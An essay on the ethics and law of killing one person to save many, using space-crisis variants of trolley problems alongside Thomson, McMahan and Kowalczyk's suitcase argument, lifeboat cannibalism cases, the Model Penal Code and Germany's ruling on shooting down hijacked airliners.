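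The American philosopher Jeff McMahan separates two kinds of permissible killing in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005). Sometimes a killing wrongs the victim, but the need to avert a disaster justifies it. At other times the victim has acted in such a way that killing them neither wrongs them nor violates their rights, even without their consent. McMahan calls such a person liable to be killed.

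If the surgeon kills a stranger to save the Earth, the stranger's family may have a claim to an apology or reparations, as Johnson argued. But if the pilot sends the asteroid onto the saboteur who disabled an earlier interceptor, the saboteur's family has no such claim. If the saboteur is liable, the pilot may do this to save just one innocent person, so the number of lives at stake doesn't have to reach a threshold.

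*Duty and Liability* (2012) lists McMahan's conditions for being liable to be killed. The threat must wrongfully harm somebody, the person must be responsible for creating it, and killing them must be necessary and proportionate. Although an asteroid can't wrong anyone, a person who stops others from deflecting it can, so the saboteur in the capsule seems to meet all four conditions.

The surgeon's case is less clear. In a variant of Thomson's footbridge case, the man on the bridge is the villain who sent the trolley towards the five. Pushing him seems far easier to justify than pushing a bystander, yet it still uses his body to stop the trolley. Warren Quinn distinguished eliminative killing, which removes a threat that the victim poses, from opportunistic killing, which gains something from the victim's presence. Shooting a gunman is eliminative, while pushing the villain or taking the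 saboteur's organs is opportunistic. One might think that liability covers only defence against wrongdoers and doesn't permit using their bodies to save others.

A good reply is that the villain ought to jump. He put the five in danger, so he has a duty to save them even if that takes a great sacrifice, and whoever pushes him only enforces that duty. This reply is more convincing for a passenger who poisoned the crew than for one who sabotaged an earlier interceptor but had nothing to do with the crew's illness, though the saboteur still bears much of the blame if the asteroid hits.

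People can also endanger others without doing anything blameworthy. McMahan holds that a resident who attacks an innocent man after mistaking him for a murderer makes himself liable to be killed. He finds an example from Thomson harder. A villain pushes a picnicker off a cliff towards you as you lie below with your leg in traction. The picnicker will kill you but survive, unless you impale him on your sun umbrella. *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* reports that most people think you may do this. But the picnicker isn't responsible for falling, so on McMahan's account he isn't liable. *Duty and Liability* argues that McMahan's responsibility condition is too restrictive.

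A villain's guilt doesn't make bystanders guilty, however. In her 1985 paper, Thomson said that if a villain starts a trolley towards five people, you may deflect it onto one, just as you could if nobody had started it. But if the villain threatens to bring a ceiling down on five people unless you send lethal fumes into one person's room, you may not obey. By the same reasoning, the pilot may deflect an asteroid that terrorists have aimed at the module, but the surgeon may not kill a passenger because terrorists demand it.

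### Someone with an hour to live

Suppose the air in the capsule will run out within the hour. Killing the person inside would take at most an hour of life from them, compared with about 438,000 hours for a healthy person with fifty years left. If killing is wrong mainly because of what the victim loses, the pilot has much less reason not to kill this person.

On the other hand, a doctor who smothers a patient with an hour to live commits murder, and few people think that a 90-year-old has a weaker right not to be killed than a 20-year-old. The hour may matter a great deal to someone who wants to say goodbye. People given up for dead are also sometimes rescued, so a real pilot could seldom be sure that only an hour of life was at stake.

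Each side seems right about part of what makes killing wrong. Killing takes away a person's future and overrides their say over their own body and life. Someone with an hour to live has little future left to lose, but as much say as anyone else. This would explain why the fact that the victim will soon die anyway matters more in the diversion version, where the main objection is the loss of life, than in the organ version, where the surgeon cuts open someone who has refused.

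The crew are doomed too, which gives the surgeon an option that the usual discussion leaves out. If their illnesses match those of Thomson's five patients, the one who needs a heart has the two lungs and two kidneys that would save the other four, provided their tissues are compatible. If the surgeon has to kill someone without consent, killing that crew member, who will die anyway, takes far less from the victim than killing the passenger would. If there is time to wait for a natural death, the surgeon doesn't have to kill anyone.

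The case for killing the passenger is strongest if there is no escape pod, because operating then saves five people and leaves the passenger hardly any worse off. Forbidding the operation would protect almost nothing except the passenger's wish not to be cut open, though some people will think that wish is reason enough not to operate.

### Volunteers

If the person killed is an astronaut who volunteered for a dangerous mission, one might argue that they have already accepted the risk of dying.

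Thomson considered the same idea about track workers, who know the risks of their work. She rejected it because nobody asks them, when they take the job, to agree to be run down whenever that would save five others. She also pointed out that turning the trolley would seem just as permissible if the six people were young children, or people who had been pushed out of helicopters. So accepting a risk can't be what makes turning the trolley permissible.

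The distinction is even sharper for the surgeon. An astronaut who accepts a one in fifty chance of dying in an accident hasn't agreed that a colleague may kill them for their organs. Only consent to the killing would waive the right not to be killed. If the passenger agrees to be killed for their organs, the surgeon no longer acts against their will, and most of the objection disappears. An agreement signed before launch is weaker, since people can change their minds about their own bodies. Holding an unwilling passenger to it would be close to what the constraint forbids.

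A promise can also strengthen the one person's protection against being killed. Thomson imagined that a mayor has put picnic tables on a disused track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever run there. A hospital convalescent is having lunch there when a trolley heads for five workmen on the other track, and the mayor is standing by the switch. Thomson thought the mayor plainly may not turn the trolley, and she was surprised that some people disagreed. A space agency that promised its passenger a safe flight would be in the mayor's position.

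### Paying a cost you would not pay yourself

The pilot could also be a volunteer. In 2008, Thomson added the option of steering the trolley onto yourself. She concluded that someone who wouldn't do this is not permitted to turn it onto anyone else, and her conclusion rests on two separate ideas.

One idea, as Kamm sets it out, is that if you want to do a good deed and can make the sacrifice it requires, you may do it only by making that sacrifice yourself. Thomson compared the bystander to someone who wants to send money to Oxfam but steals somebody else's because they don't feel like using their own. The other idea is that the one person hasn't consented to die and has no duty to, so even a pilot who would gladly have died may not sacrifice the person in the capsule.

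Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objects that people may be in no position to do something that is nonetheless right. Suppose that you wouldn't accept a blackened toenail to save five people. You could hardly feel entitled to blacken someone else's, but you should still do it if that is the only way to save them. A president who dodged the draft may be in no position to impose one, but whether the country should have a draft depends on the reasons for and against it. Shaver adds that an unwilling bystander could hand the decision to somebody who would have been willing to die. If the pilot's character were the only problem, a braver co-pilot could act instead.

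The point about consent has a different weakness. Kamm imagines that you can throw a spare life preserver either to one drowning person or to five others. You may throw it to the five, even though the one objects and has no duty to die for them. Thomson would correctly reply that this is letting someone die, not killing them. But then her argument depends on that distinction, and the lack of consent adds little to it.

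Shaver also considers a more charitable version of Thomson's argument, on which you may impose a cost on others only if you would have had a duty to bear it yourself. This permits the blackened toenail but forbids turning the trolley. Shaver doesn't apply this version to the asteroid, where it may permit the killing. Nobody has a duty to die for five strangers, but many people would think that a pilot who could save 8 billion people by dying has a duty to do so. If they are right, the pilot may push the asteroid onto the capsule when there is no other way, and Thomson's argument would permit killing one person once enough lives were at stake. A pilot who could steer the asteroid into the interceptor instead would have to do that.

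### Useful people and drawing lots

Lin and Abney's *Introduction to Astronaut Bioethics* describes a ship five days from Mars with a slow leak and too little oxygen for its crew of four. If all four keep breathing, they will all die before landing. Three can survive if one dies now, but at most two can if the captain waits even a day. The captain could volunteer, but then nobody could pilot the landing. Otherwise the captain must choose between the doctor, the engineer who keeps the habitat running and the scientist who may discover alien life. Lin and Abney ask whether the captain should make sure that a man and a woman survive so that the colony can have children, or whether the crew should draw straws.

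There is a strong case for drawing straws here. Everyone will die otherwise, so each person risks only a few days of life for a three in four chance of living. A draw also ranks no one's life above anyone else's and prevents the captain from favouring a friend.

But including the captain in the draw lowers everybody's chance of survival. If only the captain can land the ship, each of the other three survives only if one of the remaining two draws the short straw, a chance of 1/2. If the captain is exempt, each of the three has a chance of 2/3. So the doctor, the engineer and the scientist should all want the captain left out, even if they think the captain is no better than they are.

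This suggests that it is fair to favour useful people when, and only when, those who bear the burden also benefit from their usefulness. The captain easily passes this test. The doctor might pass, if the others are likely to need one on Mars. The scientist's discoveries would benefit people who aren't at risk, so exempting the scientist would burden the others for somebody else's gain. Godwin's archbishop also fails, because his books do nothing for the chambermaid.

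The crew of the interceptor fail the test as well. They are useful to everyone on Earth, but the passenger has an escape pod and gains nothing from the crew's skills that could make up for dying. Those skills still raise the stakes from 5 lives to 8 billion, but they can justify the killing only if the stakes pass a threshold, and the surgeon can't tell the passenger that the arrangement is fair to them.

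Drawing lots between the passenger and the crew wouldn't help, because the passenger is safe without it. Thomson noted that the philosopher John Taurek, who doubted that numbers should count, might want the trolley driver to flip a coin, but she doubted that anyone would want the surgeon to do so.

The case for a lottery changes if people join before they know who will need organs, because it might raise everybody's chance of living to old age. In 1975 the British philosopher John Harris described a "survival lottery", in which a computer picks a healthy person at random to be killed whenever their organs could save two or more dying patients. Lin and Abney think that astronauts should settle such questions in advance, because judgement may fail in a panic. But agreeing to let a computer choose you years later, when you are well, is different from four people agreeing on a draw when all of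 them are about to die.

### Three people in suitcases

The lottery depends on people not knowing who they will be. In *People in Suitcases*, Kowalczyk (2022) considers cases where nobody has agreed to anything, but nobody knows who the one person to be killed is.

Three people, A, B and C, are each inside a closed suitcase. A runaway trolley is heading for two of the cases, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Someone has shuffled the cases, so nobody knows who is where. You can push a lever that topples the case on the bridge onto the track, which would stop the trolley and kill the person inside.

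If you do nothing, two of the three will die, so each person's risk of death is 2/3. If you push the lever, one will die, so each person's risk is 1/3. Pushing is therefore in the interest of A, B and C, although it uses somebody's body to save the others. If the cases were open and you could see A on the bridge, pushing would save B and C but kill A.

The same could happen on the interceptor. Suppose six people are asleep in unmarked pods, and five of them have organ failure. If the ship's computer performs the surgery without revealing who is who, each person's risk of death falls from 5/6 to 1/6. With the station's 1,000 people, the risk would fall from nearly 1 to about 1 in 1,000.

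Defenders of constraints can say different things about the two cases, and Kowalczyk compares them with people who reject constraints altogether.

| View | Cases closed | Cases open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No constraints ("permissivism") | Push | Push |
| Ex-ante deontology | Push | Don't push |
| Ex-post deontology | Don't push | Don't push |
| Caspar Hare's view | Push | Either |
| Kieran Setiya's view | Either | Don't push |

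Ex-ante deontology judges an act by each person's chances before anyone knows who will be killed, and lifts the constraint against killing when the act improves everyone's chances. It seems the most humane of the views that keep a constraint. Nozick had said that a victim "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice", but in these cases the act gives everyone, including the eventual victim, a better chance of living.

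Kowalczyk objects that this view goes wrong when the decision takes time. Suppose the lever is so rusty that you have to push it from noon until the trolley arrives at 13:15, and that everyone will have looked out of their cases by 13:00. At noon pushing is best for all three, so you start. At 13:00 you see that A is on the bridge, and since pushing is now bad for A, you stop. B and C die, as they would have if you had walked away, and A is mildly traumatised by watching you. You could have predicted all this at noon.

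You might avoid the problem by looking ahead and never starting. Kowalczyk then changes the details. The lever now works instantly, you can't leave before 13:00, and toppling the case at noon rather than at 13:00 would make the two survivors listen to an extra hour of screaming. Waiting would be better for them, but you know that by 13:00 you will have seen who is on the bridge and will refuse to topple it. So you topple it at noon, and the two survivors suffer only so that you don't find out whom you are killing.

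Or you might make a plan at noon and stick to it after the cases open. Thomson held a view like this in her 1990 book *The Realm of Rights*. Kowalczyk objects that it makes the distant past matter too much. Suppose you foresaw in 1990 that you would find A, B and C in this situation in 2020, with the cases open. Whether you may push in 2020 would depend on whether your vision included who was on the bridge, which is hard to believe.

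Hare and Setiya try to reduce the contrast between open and closed cases. Hare thinks that as you learn more about people's lives, your reasons for and against pushing become harder to compare. Setiya thinks that a person's interest in surviving is hard to weigh against their autonomy even in closed cases. Both views permit you to start pushing at noon and stop at 13:00, so the rusty lever raises the same problem for them.

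### Refusing to push at all

A defender of constraints could avoid these puzzles by never pushing. Kowalczyk's answer builds on an argument by Hare that splits the killing into steps, each affecting only one person.

A second track runs next to the first, with its own trolley, footbridge and three suitcases full of sand. Button *a* moves A to the matching place on the second track, without showing you where that is, and topples whatever is on the second bridge. If A was on the first bridge, A is now on the second one and dies. Otherwise A is safe. So the button cuts A's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and doesn't affect B or C. Buttons *b* and *c* do the same for B and C. It seems you should press each of them. But pressing all three does exactly what the lever did, and the defender says you mustn't push the lever.

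You could reply that whether you should press *a* depends on what you will do next. To address this reply, Kowalczyk replaces the buttons with a timer that you can stop at any of four moments.

| When you stop the timer | Who moves to the second track | Other effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 | Nobody | The survivor is mildly traumatised |
| 12:30 | A, B and C | None |
| 13:00 | A and B | None |
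| 13:30 | A | None |
| Never | Nobody | None |

The argument works backwards from 13:30. You should stop the timer then, because that is better for A and changes nothing for the others. Knowing this, you should stop it at 13:00, because that is better for B. By the same reasoning, you should stop it at 12:30 for C's sake. But stopping it at 12:30 amounts to pushing the lever, so someone who refuses to push must stop it at 12:00. Two people then die and the third is traumatised, though never touching the timer would have spared the third person the trauma.

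To escape, the defender would have to refuse at some point to reduce one person's risk of death when nobody else is affected. Kowalczyk calls this "causal fetishism" because it puts how a death comes about ahead of the interests of the only person concerned. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* similarly objects that the difference between doing and allowing harm doesn't matter in the right way to the people who might be harmed.

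The argument is a problem even for the modest exception in the doomed passenger case, which allows a killing when it leaves nobody worse off. Suppose the cases are open and a machine moves the three people round, so that A is on the bridge first, then B, then C, then A again. You can topple whoever is on the bridge, or walk away and stop the machine. If you wait until the end, B and C die, so it is better to topple C at C's turn, since C would die anyway and this saves B. But rather than kill C to save A and B, you should walk away while C is on the bridge. Rather than let A and B die then, you should have toppled B at B's turn, since B would die anyway. Repeating this reasoning leads back to walking away at the start, which is worse than waiting until the end because Kowalczyk supposes it would slightly traumatise A.

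### How defenders of constraints can answer

Perhaps only the interest of whoever is actually on the bridge counts. That person would beg you to stop if they knew they were there, and they seem to benefit only because nobody knows who they are. I think this is the most natural reply. Kowalczyk answers that we should judge people's prospects by the best information available, and adds that the story can be changed so that a genuinely random process settles who is on the bridge only after you have committed yourself, so that nobody is yet the person who will die when you make the decision.

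Another reply is that what people would want isn't the same as what they have agreed to. If all three shout "push" from inside their suitcases, they have given you permission, and it is no stranger for the past to matter here than it is with promises. If they are asleep or can't speak, you are guessing what they would want. Kowalczyk objects to relying on autonomy here because the case would seem no different if the three were children too young to have any.

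*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* defends Kowalczyk's argument. A comment on the essay justifies constraints as commitments that help people trust one another and avoid reasoning badly under pressure. Someone who accepts constraints for this reason needn't care much about suitcases, because no one's trust depends on them. But this justification gives up the idea that the passenger has a right that would hold even if breaking it had no effect on trust. The essay also raises an awkward question for people who would stick to a plan. If everyone's chances improve now when an agent commits to always saving the greater number, shouldn't that agent commit to becoming a consequentialist?

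*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* also borrows a problem from Hare for anyone who treats open and closed suitcases differently. Suppose you can see a red ear sticking out of a crack in the suitcase on the bridge. You now know something about the person inside, but it is unclear whether you know who it is. Knowledge of people comes in degrees, and it is hard to say how much would make pushing wrong.

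Kowalczyk concludes that we should give up constraints. But a defender can reply that doing so means accepting that the surgeon may kill a healthy passenger for the crew, while someone who never pushes only has to accept that, in a very contrived situation with a timer, acting rightly at each moment will leave somebody a little worse off for no benefit. I would accept the second, though the argument does show that constraints can't simply be a way of looking after each person's interests, as Nozick's remark suggested. Threshold deontologists also avoid the problem once the Earth is in danger, since they would push whether or not the cases were open.

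### Behind a veil of ignorance

The closed suitcases happen to hide who the victims are, and some theorists deliberately imagine similar ignorance to work out what is impartial. The economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1953 that an impartial choice is the one you would make if you had an equal chance of being anyone affected. John Rawls later used a "veil of ignorance" to choose principles of justice for a whole society, though he denied that people behind it should assume they had an equal chance of being anyone.

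In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance on moral dilemmas. Some participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people in a footbridge case, and said what they would want the decision-maker to do. When they then judged the ordinary version, they were more likely to approve of sacrificing the one person than participants who had gone straight to it. The researchers found similar effects in a medical dilemma, a choice between charities and a question about self-driving cars. They also ran further experiments to check that participants weren't merely repeating their first answer.

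Thinking about one's own chances can change people's minds, but that doesn't show whether it improves their judgement. The standard objection is that a choice made in imagined ignorance has no authority over someone who knows who is on the bridge. Kowalczyk argues that if it is wrong to do a series of things that leaves someone worse off for nothing, and wrong to let the distant past decide what you may do now, then anyone who would push when the cases are closed must also push when they are open. Defenders of constraints therefore have to refuse to push even behind the veil, rather than just dismiss it.

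The veil also hides who tied whom to the track, which is a weakness when the victims' identities matter. In Thomson's Mafia case, someone with an equal chance of being any of the six would have a 5/6 chance of being a gangster, and so would want the passer-by to kill the workman, whom the gang had tied to the side track so that he would be killed instead of them. A defender of the veil can reply that we should choose general rules behind it, and that a rule which rewarded this trick would soon lead to more people being tied to tracks. That is a good reason to spare the workman, but the more obvious reason is that he did nothing wrong.

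## How has the law treated killing some people to save others?

Judges have rarely had to decide a real case of killing some people to save others. The two decisions lawyers cite most often both concern lifeboats. In each, the court held that the killing was a crime, but the sentence came to only six months in prison.

### Two lifeboats

In April 1841 the American ship *William Brown* hit an iceberg 250 miles from land. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*, 31 passengers went down with the ship, while the crew and the other passengers got into two boats. The larger boat held 41 people and leaked. When the sea grew rough the next night, the sailors threw 16 passengers, but no sailors, overboard to lighten it. A passing ship rescued the other 25 in the morning.

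Alexander Holmes was the only one of these sailors the authorities could find in Philadelphia, and they charged him with the manslaughter of one passenger, Francis Askin. In his instructions to the jury, reported in *United States v. Holmes*, Justice Henry Baldwin accepted that necessity can make a killing lawful. If only one of two people can survive and they owe each other nothing, neither commits a crime by struggling for the only means of safety. But the danger must be immediate and overwhelming, and the killer must have no duty to put the victim's safety first.

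Sailors have a duty to passengers, so Baldwin said that they may not sacrifice passengers to save themselves. He exempted the captain and as many sailors as the boat needed, because without them everyone would die. He thought that people with equal rights should draw lots to choose the victim if there was time, and that the others could use force on a loser who resisted. Holmes's lawyers had already argued, in answer to the prosecution, that nobody draws lots at midnight in a sinking boat, and that it was more humane of the crew to spare the women and the married couples.

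After deliberating for about 16 hours, the jury found Holmes guilty and recommended mercy. Baldwin could have sentenced him to three years and a $1,000 fine, but he imposed six months' hard labour and a $20 fine. President Tyler refused a pardon, though the government later cancelled the penalty.

Nothing in Baldwin's instructions depended on 25 people living and 16 dying. What counted was which people the sailors killed.

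In July 1884 the English yacht *Mignonette* sank in the South Atlantic. Its crew of four got into an open boat with two tins of turnips, and later caught a turtle. The jury in *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* found that by the twentieth day the men had eaten nothing for eight days. The captain, Thomas Dudley, had suggested drawing lots, but a sailor named Brooks refused and nobody asked Richard Parker, the 17-year-old ship's boy. Parker was lying helpless after drinking seawater. Dudley killed him with the agreement of the mate, Edwin Stephens, and the three men fed on his body until a ship picked them up four days later.

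The jury also found that the men would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker would probably have died first. It left the judges to decide whether this was murder, and they held unanimously that it was. In the England and Wales High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted that the men had suffered terribly, but denied that anyone may kill an innocent person to save their own life. He asked, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" If the person who will benefit decides, they will choose the weakest, as Dudley had. Coleridge also pointed out that the killing would have been pointless if a ship had appeared the next day or not at all.

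These reasons apply only partly to the surgeon, who isn't ill and doesn't choose the passenger for being weak. The outcome in the constructed case is also certain. But the ruling is broader than the reasons for it, since it rejects necessity as a defence to murder with no exception for large numbers.

One of the other judges, Grove, argued that if two men may kill Parker to save three lives, then two of the three survivors may later kill the third, and the stronger of the last two may kill the weaker. Three people could then be lawfully killed to give a fourth a chance. This is an argument against a rule that lets anyone kill to survive. A rule that allowed killing only to save more people than were killed would no longer apply when two men were left, because killing one would then save only one.

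Coleridge thought the American court had convicted Holmes correctly, but on the "somewhat strange ground" that the sailors should have chosen the victims by ballot. He missed Baldwin's main point, that sailors have a duty to their passengers. The judges sentenced Dudley and Stephens to death, and the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison.

### Choosing the lesser evil

A defendant who pleads necessity admits breaking the law but argues that doing so prevented something worse. Courts have accepted this defence for many lesser offences. *Survival Homicide in Space* (Freitas, 1978), a paper for a course at the University of Santa Clara's law school, gives the examples of escaping from a burning prison and shooting a moose out of season to protect a ranch. The defence is much harder to apply to murder.

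English judges still generally refuse the defence of necessity to anyone charged with murder. They came closest to an exception in 2000, when the Court of Appeal let surgeons separate conjoined twins in *Re A*. The operation was certain to kill the weaker girl, who depended on her sister's heart and lungs, but without it both would have died within months. The judges stressed that the facts were unusual, because the weaker twin could not live long in any case and keeping her alive was killing her sister. A healthy passenger with an escape pod could live much longer, and keeping that passenger alive would not be what kills the others.

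American law has an alternative in the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, wrote for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. Section 3.02 justifies conduct that the defendant believes necessary to avoid a harm greater than the one the broken law exists to prevent. The defence fails if the legislature has already settled the matter, and it is limited for people who carelessly caused the emergency. If the surgeon had negligently poisoned the crew, for instance, the defence might be available against a charge of murder but not negligent homicide.

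The drafters deliberately included killing. They wrote that taking a life may promote the value that the law of homicide protects, and that leaving such cases out would be "particularly unfortunate". They also answered Coleridge's question, because under the Code which harm was greater is decided at trial, not by the defendant.

Read literally, section 3.02 could justify the surgeon even when only five lives are at stake, because five deaths are a greater harm than one. The section doesn't distinguish between diverting a danger onto someone and taking their organs. A court could still reject the defense by holding that the law of murder is meant to protect people's control over their own bodies as well as to limit deaths, but the text doesn't require this.

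Other American lawmakers have been more cautious. New York's statute requires that the harm avoided "clearly outweigh" the harm done. In 1970 the staff of a national commission proposed a federal rule under which killing one person to save one other would be a crime, but killing one to save two could be lawful. Wisconsin's rule, as Freitas quotes it, gives a defence to people who act under pressure from "natural physical forces" to prevent imminent public disaster or death, but the defence only reduces murder to manslaughter. An asteroid seems to be such a force, so a surgeon who killed someone to save the Earth from one could have been guilty of manslaughter in Wisconsin. The rule would not have covered a surgeon who killed because terrorists demanded it.

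### Three astronauts with air for two

Freitas took his central case from Martin Caidin's novel *Marooned*. Three astronauts are stuck in orbit, rescue is four hours away, and they have only enough oxygen for two of them to last that long. In the novel, the commander ends the discussion by putting on his spacesuit and going outside. Freitas asks how the law would treat the other two if they had killed him instead.

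Freitas first asks whose law would apply. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that has registered a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its personnel. Countries also often claim jurisdiction over their own citizens, so a crew of several nationalities could face competing claims. "Personnel" may not include passengers, but he doubts that this would stop the country of registration from prosecuting.

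Freitas thinks that *Holmes* is the controlling decision if the spacecraft is American. The three astronauts are all crew, so none has a special duty to protect the others. With hours to spare, they would have to draw lots, and could then lawfully kill the loser. If two of them overpowered the third instead, they would be guilty. If there are also passengers, Freitas infers that there should be two lotteries, with the crew drawing among themselves before they can make any passenger take part.

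The outcome would differ under the other rules. On an English spacecraft, the killing would be murder even after a fair draw. Under the Model Penal Code, saving two lives by taking one might be justified, and section 3.02 doesn't mention drawing lots.

*Holmes* is less helpful to the surgeon. If the surgeon counts as a member of the crew, the passenger is the person the surgeon most clearly has a duty to protect. Baldwin did exempt sailors whom the boat needed, and the interceptor needs its five pilots. But his reason was that everyone would die without them, and someone who can leave in an escape pod would not. The exemption also only protects the pilots from being sacrificed, and doesn't permit killing a passenger to keep them alive. *Holmes* fits better with taking organs from one of the dying crew members to save the other four.

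Freitas reviews many disasters and finds that people almost never kill to survive. In 1953, for example, 22 men trapped in a sunken Turkish submarine prayed and sent messages to their families as the air ran out. But he predicts that such killings may become accepted in space, and perhaps common, because a crew can calculate exactly how much air is left and rescue is so far away. No crew has yet faced the choice, and his examples are evidence against the prediction, since most of the people in them refused to kill even after giving up hope.

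One of his arguments for allowing the killing is weaker still. In 1973 the United States had 55,800 road deaths and about 122 million drivers, or one death for every 2,190 drivers. Freitas reasons that if Americans accept that for convenience, they should accept killing one person to save far fewer than 2,190 lives. But drivers share both a small risk and the benefit of taking it, whereas the astronaut who loses the draw is certain to be killed by the others.

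### The hijacked airliner

Unlike the lifeboat courts, which judged people who had already killed, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether a parliament may permit such killing in advance. The case concerned the Aviation Security Act, which parliament passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and an incident in January 2003, when an armed man in a light aircraft circled Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone intended to use it to destroy human lives and there was no other way to prevent this.

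Six people challenged the law, arguing that they flew often and might be on such an aircraft. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared section 14(3) void because the federal parliament had no power to pass it, and because shooting down innocent passengers and crew violates their right to life together with their human dignity, which the constitution calls inviolable. The court reasoned that the hijackers already treat these people as objects, and that the state would do the same by killing them to save others.

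The government's defenders had several replies, and the court rejected each of them:

- Passengers do not accept the risk of being shot down by boarding a plane. The court called this idea an "entirely preposterous fiction".
- Passengers do not become part of the weapon because hijackers have turned the plane into one.
- The state must protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

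The most important reply was that the passengers are doomed anyway. The court answered that every life has the same constitutional protection however long it will last, and it also doubted that anyone could know the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told the judges that fighter crews can see little of what is happening inside a hijacked aircraft, and that the hijackers' aims usually remain speculation until the end. The passengers might also do something that made shooting unnecessary.

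In the spacecraft case the outcome is certain, so the doubts about the facts disappear. The principle still applies, and it protects the person in the capsule, whose air will run out within the hour, as much as anyone else. Many philosophers would disagree, because they think having little time left matters, at least when a danger is diverted.

The court's idea of treating people as objects is also wider than the one philosophers use to distinguish the surgeon from the pilot. By Thomson's test, the air force does not use the passengers, because shooting down the plane would save the people below just as well if no innocent people were on board. Their deaths are a side effect, like the death in the capsule. The court still described them as killed "as a means to save others". It would probably also strike down a law that authorised the pilot to push the asteroid onto the capsule.

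How the law would treat a real deflection is less clear, because a deflection usually puts people at risk without making their deaths certain. The court touched on this when it considered falling debris. According to evidence it had heard, the air force shouldn't shoot if this was certain to harm people in a densely populated area. The judges treated that as a question to decide case by case, and did not think the danger to people on the ground made the law itself invalid.

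The court's judgement depended heavily on who was on board. It had no objection in principle to shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only attackers. It reasoned that attackers can turn back at any time, and that holding them responsible for their choices respects them as persons, which is close to the idea of liability. The number of people in the target area played no part in its argument about dignity.

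The court left open whether citizens might have a duty to give up their lives when nothing else can save the community and its legal order from destruction. It didn't need to decide this, because section 14(3) dealt with crimes and accidents that did not threaten the existence of the state. Such a situation resembles Walzer's supreme emergency. The ruling would cover an asteroid heading for one city but might not cover one heading for Earth, although the judges had in mind deliberate attacks on the political order rather than natural disasters. The court also left open whether a pilot who shot down an airliner anyway would be guilty of a crime.

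### The votes on "Terror"

Ferdinand von Schirach, a German lawyer and writer, wrote a play about that second question. In *Terror*, which opened in October 2015, terrorists hijack an airliner with 164 people on board and steer it towards a stadium with 70,000 people inside. Lars Koch, an air force major, shoots it down against orders and goes on trial for murder. The audience decides the verdict, and von Schirach wrote an ending for each result. There are about 427 people in the stadium for every person on the plane, and those on the plane will probably die whatever Koch does.

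According to *Ferdinand von Schirach* (Schulze Zurmussen, 2026), 123 theatres in 32 countries have staged the play, and 603,129 people have seen it. Von Schirach told The Theatre Times that the vote is almost always about 60 to 40 for acquittal. One London performance in 2017 had a fairly typical result, with Everything Theatre reporting 196 votes to acquit and 104 to convict. When German public television showed a film version in October 2016, about 87 per cent of those who voted chose to acquit.

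Despite the large numbers, these votes aren't a survey of public opinion, because the voters chose to take part. Theatregoers paid for a ticket. INPUT Archive reports that television viewers could vote online, by telephone or by text message, so the result counts only those who made the effort. The large difference between the two audiences suggests that the result depends on who votes and how. Voting wasn't always private either. Revierpassagen (2015) reported that spectators in Düsseldorf walked through a "guilty" or a "not guilty" door, where their companions could see them.

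The play also influences the audience's verdict. Schulze Zurmussen points out that it presents Koch as a model citizen, with good school results and a family. The judge tells the audience that it can only convict or acquit, and rules out a conviction followed by a pardon. Von Schirach never separates the question of whether shooting was right from the question of whether Koch deserves punishment. He also leaves out earlier rulings that would probably have settled the first question in a real German court.

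It is therefore hard to say what the 40 per cent who convict Koch believe. Some may think he did wrong, and others that he did right but broke the law. The experiments suggest that people accept a killing more readily when it saves many more people than it kills, when the victims are doomed and when their deaths are a side effect. All three are true in Koch's case, so a fair number of those who convict him may be voting on whether he broke the law.

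### Justified, excused or treated with mercy

A court could also acquit Koch either because his act was justified, and so lawful, or because it was excused, meaning that it was unlawful but he isn't blamed for it. The difference matters to the victim. *Der verantwortungsausschließende Notstand* (Hefendehl, 2023), a text for law students, explains that nobody has a right of self-defence against a justified act, but anyone may fight back against an act that is only excused. If killing the passenger is justified, the passenger may not resist the surgeon. Baldwin likewise thought that a person who loses a lottery may not resist.

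German courts do not accept that killing one person is justified by saving others, however many would be saved. Section 34 of the criminal code justifies an act that protects a clearly weightier interest, but Germany's highest criminal court, the Federal Court of Justice, won't weigh lives against each other under it. In the court's best-known case, from 1988, two people had convinced a man that a being called the Cat King would kill millions of people unless the man sacrificed a particular woman, and he tried to murder her. The court held that section 34 could not justify this even if millions of people, or all humanity, had been in danger. A University of Potsdam model answer to a student exercise based on the case reaches the same conclusion about killing one person to save 160,000, even though the victim would have died anyway.

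A minority of German scholars would allow weighing lives against each other in some cases. Schulze Zurmussen describes their argument that the state can't be obliged to protect, whatever the consequences, people who have only seconds to live when others can still be saved. They would let Koch shoot down the airliner but would forbid forced organ donation, because the donor isn't exposed to the danger that threatens the others.

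The rules give different results for a surgeon who kills the passenger to save the Earth.

| Rule | Does the number saved matter? | Does it matter who is killed? | Likely result for the surgeon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English law since 1884 | No | Only in very unusual cases | Murder |
| *Holmes* | No | Yes, crew before passengers | Guilty, if the surgeon is crew |
| Model Penal Code | Yes | Not in the wording | Probably justified |
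| Wisconsin's rule, as of 1978 | Not in the wording | No | Manslaughter |
| German criminal law | Not for justification | Attackers lose protection | Unlawful, possibly excused |

The German excuse depends on who is saved. Section 35 of the criminal code covers a person who acts unlawfully to avert a danger to their own life, body or freedom, or to that of a relative or someone close to them. The danger can be a continuing one that could turn into harm at any moment, according to a ruling summarised in HRRS, a German criminal law journal. Freitas describes an older case in which a sports teacher pushed a man out of a leaking rowing boat to save herself. He drowned, and the court acquitted her under an earlier version of this rule.

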